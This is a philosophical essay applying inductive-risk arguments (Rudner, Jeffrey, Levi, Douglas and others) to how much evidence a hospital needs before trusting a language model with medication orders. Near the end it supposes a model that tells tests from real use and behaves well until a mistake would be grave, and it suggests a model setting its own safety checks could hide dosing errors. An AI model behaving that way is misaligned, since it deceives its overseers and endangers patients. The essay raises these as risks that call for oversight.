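Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, uses the example of someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, skating is worth trying as long as the probability that the ice will break is below one half. A skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break puts that probability at 0.2 and should skate. The same reasoning can also justify acting when success is unlikely. Jeffrey has Socrates defend inquiry on the ground that knowledge is worth much more than the effort wasted if inquiry fails. If it is worth 1,000 times more, inquiry is rational even with one chance in a thousand of success.

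For grave losses the limit becomes very strict. Suppose each good release by the model saves the hospital $2 in staff time. The zero-failure bound then gives the number of clean, representative tests that the hospital needs:

| Loss from a bad release | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the benefit ($18) | 10% | 29 | 44 |
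| 999 times ($1,998) | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 999,999 times (about $2 million) | 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The pharmacy's 3,000 clean orders are just enough to justify relying on the model if a bad release costs $1,998, which is very little for an overdose that might kill someone. If a bad release costs $2 million, the pharmacy would need about 30 years of clean orders at 275 a day, and its supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

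No hospital asks a pharmacist for three million orders without a mistake, though. The figure is so high because the calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong when the hospital doesn't use the model. In fact, a pharmacist would handle the order and would sometimes sign an unsafe one. Let q be the pharmacists' own rate of bad releases, c the staff time saved per order, and D the harm from a bad release. The model does better on average if pD is less than qD + c, which means

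p < q + c/D

With c at $2 and D at $2 million, c/D is one in a million, so the model has to be practically as safe as the pharmacists. If the pharmacists release one unsafe order in 2,000, about 6,000 tests with no unsafe release would be enough at 95% confidence. To use this formula, the hospital also has to test its pharmacists.

The choice of 95% is itself a judgment of the kind Rudner described. The same 3,000 orders support a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence but not at 99%. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual risks of error and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. Running another 1,600 tests would reduce the pharmacy's risk of missing a failure rate above 0.1% through luck, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Whether the extra tests are worth the trouble depends on how serious the consequences of missing it would be.

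MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that significance tests are a poor model of risk assessment. The hospital could indeed do without a confidence level, because the average gain depends only on the average of the failure rates that remain plausible. If we start from Laplace's uniform prior, 998 orders without a failure bring that average down to 0.1%. But somebody has to choose the prior, and the hospital would approve the model sooner with an optimistic one. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of Rudner's argument, but reply that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle.

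### Judgments made before the result

Hempel considered only the final step, when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues that researchers take the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential study in 1978, and pathologists later re-examined its rat liver slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once, in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each examination produced a different tumor count. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on some slides and decided those by majority vote.

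If pathologists count every doubtful growth as harmless, they will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may allow too much dioxin, but if they count every one as cancer, industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Pathologists who don't know which slides came from dosed rats can't bias the comparison, but in this study the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other damage that identified them. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to weigh the two kinds of mistake.

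The pharmacy faced similar choices when it scored its test. Suppose the model released two doses that were slightly too high, and the pharmacist marked both as acceptable because a healthy adult would have tolerated them. A stricter colleague would have counted both as bad releases, raising the 95% limit from 0.10% to about 0.21%. The result would then no longer meet the 0.1% threshold, even though the model's behavior was the same.

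### Could the company just report the number?

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on those probabilities. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children, so if the laboratory simply accepts or rejects the batch, it will fail one of them. If it reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can decide.

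Jeffrey's example fits the word "aligned" well. A company that says only that its model is aligned gives the catering manager and the pharmacist the same answer. It would help both more by reporting how often the model fails and at which tasks.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, and admitted that his view still needed a satisfactory theory of probability. Douglas has since argued that Jeffrey's answer starts a regress, in which every probability needs a further probability that it is right.

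In practice the regress may be short. The pharmacy can estimate, perhaps roughly, how likely the assumptions behind its 0.1% limit are to hold, and stop there. But if it has no figure for the chance that the scorer missed something, it will probably treat that chance as negligible. That looks a lot like accepting a hypothesis, and how carefully the pharmacy should check that hypothesis depends on how much harm a missed overdose could do.

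Anthropic's practice of stating a level of risk instead of calling a model aligned is close to what Jeffrey wanted, but "low" isn't a probability. It could mean that the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million, and whether to use the model at all could depend on which it is.

### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi had a different objection. In papers from 1960 and 1962, he agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. He argued that only people deciding how to act have to weigh the practical consequences of error. Someone who wants only to believe truths can be more or less cautious, and can suspend judgment when the evidence is thin, without considering who would benefit.

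The discovery of the Higgs boson shows how scientists might set a strict standard of evidence for technical reasons, without having to consider how many people a mistake would hurt. Before physicists announced the particle in 2012, they required a signal that chance alone would produce only about once in 3.5 million tries. They were this strict because they were searching many possible masses, which made a chance bump somewhere likely, and because some of their background models might have been wrong.

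Levi's and Jeffrey's objections can't both be entirely right, since Levi thinks scientists accept hypotheses and Jeffrey thinks they don't. But either one, if right, would block Rudner's conclusion about scientists in general.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton replies that Rudner uses "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, scientists investigate nature and say what the evidence supports. Most of what they accept has no foreseeable effect on anyone. Niels Bohr, for example, couldn't have raised his standards to allow for nuclear bombs when he proposed his model of the atom in 1913. In the broader sense, scientists are also members of society, and ethical questions arise for them in that role, such as whether to endorse a procedure in a published manual for preparing drugs.

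These objections are fairly persuasive about electrons, but they apply poorly to a company that tells a hospital its model is aligned. On the license reading, the company has permitted nurses to rely on the model. That is an action, like endorsing a procedure in Norton's drug manual, and Levi agrees that actions require us to weigh consequences. Jeffrey leaves the weighing to whoever decides about the vaccine, but a company that issues a license has taken over part of the corresponding decision about the model. The hospital also cannot suspend judgment, as Levi's truth-seeker can, because every order on the ward is eventually either released or held.

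An engineer at the company who privately believes the model wants patients to be safe may still be in the position Levi describes, but that changes when the engineer tells the hospital. Douglas points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and she holds scientists responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their errors.

### The tester who only reports

An independent tester has a better chance of avoiding these judgments. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, separates two parts of evaluating a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Comparing its answers with the correct ones requires no social values, but judging whether the resulting score is good enough for some use does. A tester who reports "no bad releases in 3,000 orders, chosen and scored as follows" does only the first part and leaves the hospital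 to judge whether that result is good enough.

The doubtful cases needn't undo this, because the tester can report the limit both ways, as 0.10% if the two high doses were acceptable and 0.21% if they weren't. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz suggests that scientists can go further and give conditional advice. Seismologists who put the chance of a major earthquake at 5%, for example, can tell people to leave home if being caught there would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving. The pharmacy's tester could similarly write that 3,000 clean orders are enough only for someone whose loss from a bad release would be less than about 1,000 times their gain from a good one.

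Even this tester must choose which orders to include, and Karaca accepts that values affect the choice of test data. The hospital learns nothing about kidney patients from a test that includes none, however neutrally the tester reports the score. If the tester also knows that the director will take "no bad releases" as permission to let the model write the rules, then by Douglas's argument about foreseeable error, the tester would have to warn the director.

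### Costs built into the model

Rudner's kind of judgment also affects a model's behavior through training. When engineers train a classifier, they can assign a penalty to each type of mistake, and training adjusts the program to make the total penalty as low as possible. In Karaca's example, a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. If the bank considers bad loans worse than lost customers, engineers penalize wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections, and training on the same data produces a program that rejects more applicants.

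Treating all mistakes alike can make a program useless. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that labels every patient healthy is right 99% of the time. Karaca therefore argues that engineers have to consider how much risk the intended users can tolerate, and that they can't determine this from the data alone.

The hospital's model can err by holding a safe order or by releasing a dangerous one. If the developer penalized unnecessary holds heavily because earlier customers complained about delays, the model may release doubtful orders that this hospital would want it to hold. It might do so even if patient safety is one of its goals, because training also taught it how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. So before the hospital asks how often the model fails, it should ask what the developer counted as a failure and how heavily it penalized each kind.

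### More evidence, and other kinds of evidence

When a mistake would be grave, the hospital can't collect enough clean tests, so it needs other kinds of evidence. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that when inductive risk is higher, we need more independent evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, and we need to know more about how it reaches its answers.

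Sullivan compares two image classifiers whose workings are about equally hard to understand. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance matters, so there is good outside evidence for what the program does. The other was said to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, in support of a theory about prenatal hormones and face shape. The science is disputed, and people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics, so Sullivan thinks we should demand much more evidence before accepting it. When its developers highlighted the parts of each image that mattered most to the program, they found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, so its accuracy lent little support to a theory about face shape.

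Sullivan asks when a model helps us explain something, and explicitly sets aside the question of when to use one. She also allows that some high-stakes uses may need *less* transparency. That seems right for ward orders, where the hospital can check thousands of cases and doesn't need to know why the model gets them right. It's much less plausible for the shortage, where the only outside evidence is a few replays of past shortages.

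Her advice about resources does carry over. If a reliable way of looking inside a model takes far more computing power than an unreliable one, she would require researchers to use the reliable one when the stakes are high. A company that wants hospitals to let its model write dosing rules could reasonably be held to the same requirement.

### Does "aligned" stop being true when the stakes rise?

If the hospital needs more evidence when a mistake would be graver, perhaps whether the model *is* aligned also depends on how grave the mistake would be. Some philosophers think knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. In Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah sees long lines at her bank on a Friday. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago and decides to come back the next day. She seems to know the bank will be open if nothing depends on it, but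 not if she would miss an important payment by being wrong, even though her evidence is the same. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a related view, on which people who know something are entitled to act on it, so Hannah doesn't know the bank will be open if the stakes are too high for her to act on her belief.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, treat Rudner's argument as this view applied to science, and reject it. They think scientists can set their standards of evidence without being arbitrary or appealing to social values. In their view, using those values would weaken scientific conclusions, since people who disagree about values may have no shared way to settle the matter. They also distinguish whether the evidence is good enough for science from whether it is good enough for a practical decision.

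Suppose that at noon the ward runs out of the glucose that nurses give to patients whose blood sugar has dropped too far. A bad release is now far more likely to kill a patient, so the head pharmacist would be right to stop relying on the model until more glucose arrives. But it would be strange to say that the model was aligned in the morning and misaligned in the afternoon, since neither the model nor the orders have changed.

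On the stance-relative reading, the description "wants the patient safe" predicts the model's releases as well after noon as before, but after noon people must be surer of it before acting on it. The license reading allows much the same conclusion, provided the company stated the stakes. "Aligned for ward orders, as long as glucose is available" was true all day, but by noon it no longer covered the ward. If the company said only "aligned", its hearers have to supply the limits themselves, and the sentence may be true as the catering manager understands it and false as the pharmacist does. Similarly, the same child can count as tall in a classroom but not on a basketball court.

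Stakes can still affect whether the claim is true when two descriptions tie, because a ward without glucose might have reason to count dangerous misses more heavily and so choose a different description. In ordinary cases, though, Stanley's view is more plausible as an account of what the director knows than of what the model is like. At noon the director may stop knowing that the model is aligned, even if it still is.

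### Whose loss counts?

The formula B/(B + L) doesn't specify whose benefit and loss to include. Suppose a bad release does $2 million worth of harm to a patient, but the hospital pays only $1,998 on average, because few patients find out what happened and fewer sue. If the hospital counts only its own money, it will accept a failure rate of 0.1% and stop after 3,000 clean tests. If it counts the patient's loss, it will need 3 million.

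Jeffrey's physician can weigh the risks for a particular child, perhaps with the parents. A patient on the ward usually can't choose the model's failure rate, because the software works the same way for everybody, so someone has to choose for all of them. The director gains from the savings and is badly placed to do it alone. A committee that includes patients would be better, and so would a regulator that sets a minimum standard for every hospital. They may still disagree about how many delayed doses to accept to avoid one overdose, since delays hurt patients too.

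Often the people who rely on a system don't know that anyone chose a threshold. Magnus describes a hospital technician who prepares blood results by standard methods without understanding the trade-offs behind them, which reflect the values of whoever designed the methods, possibly long ago. Magnus borrows Per Wikman-Svahn's term "value inertia" for the way a practice can keep reflecting old values after people have forgotten them. Software can be worse, because if its makers cut corners to meet a deadline, the risks its users run may not reflect anyone's considered values.

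A nurse who stops recalculating doses because the company called the model aligned is in the technician's position. The company would help by publishing the failure rate it considers acceptable, the losses it had in mind and who approved them. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that part of the scientific method is out of control if those judgments go unexamined. A patients' group could then at least dispute the company's choices.

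### When there are no numbers to put in

In the drug shortage, nobody can estimate p, because the model has never written a rule that a hospital used. L is barely easier to estimate, since a bad rule might cause a few uncomfortable nights or several deaths, depending on how soon somebody notices a pattern across wards.

Jeffrey discusses what to do when no probability can be justified. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The hospital can apply it without probabilities, and may need only to rank the bad results. But minimax doesn't automatically exclude the model. If the pharmacists take too long to write the rules by hand, some patients could go without insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes can die within days without it.

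Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic as a general policy, since it amounts to treating nature as an intelligent opponent that wants us to lose. Wald acknowledged that nature is not such an opponent. Jeffrey still thought extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when it is.

A language model might be one of those cases. If it had bad goals and could tell tests from real use, it might behave well until a mistake would be grave, and comparing it to an opponent would then be fairly accurate. The ward record can't rule this out. That is a reason to give the worst case more weight than we would for a new brand of insulin pump, which can't choose when to fail.

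The hospital can also limit the harm a mistake would do. The model could draft the rules and a pharmacist could check every interval and conversion. One ward could then try them for two days, with extra glucose checks and the old rules ready to restore. If those checks catch nine out of ten dangerous drops in blood sugar before they do harm, the average loss falls to about a tenth of what it was, and so does the number of clean tests the formula requires. The pharmacists should write the schedule for the glucose checks themselves, because a model that sets both the doses and the checks could make a mistake in the checks that hides a mistake in the doses.
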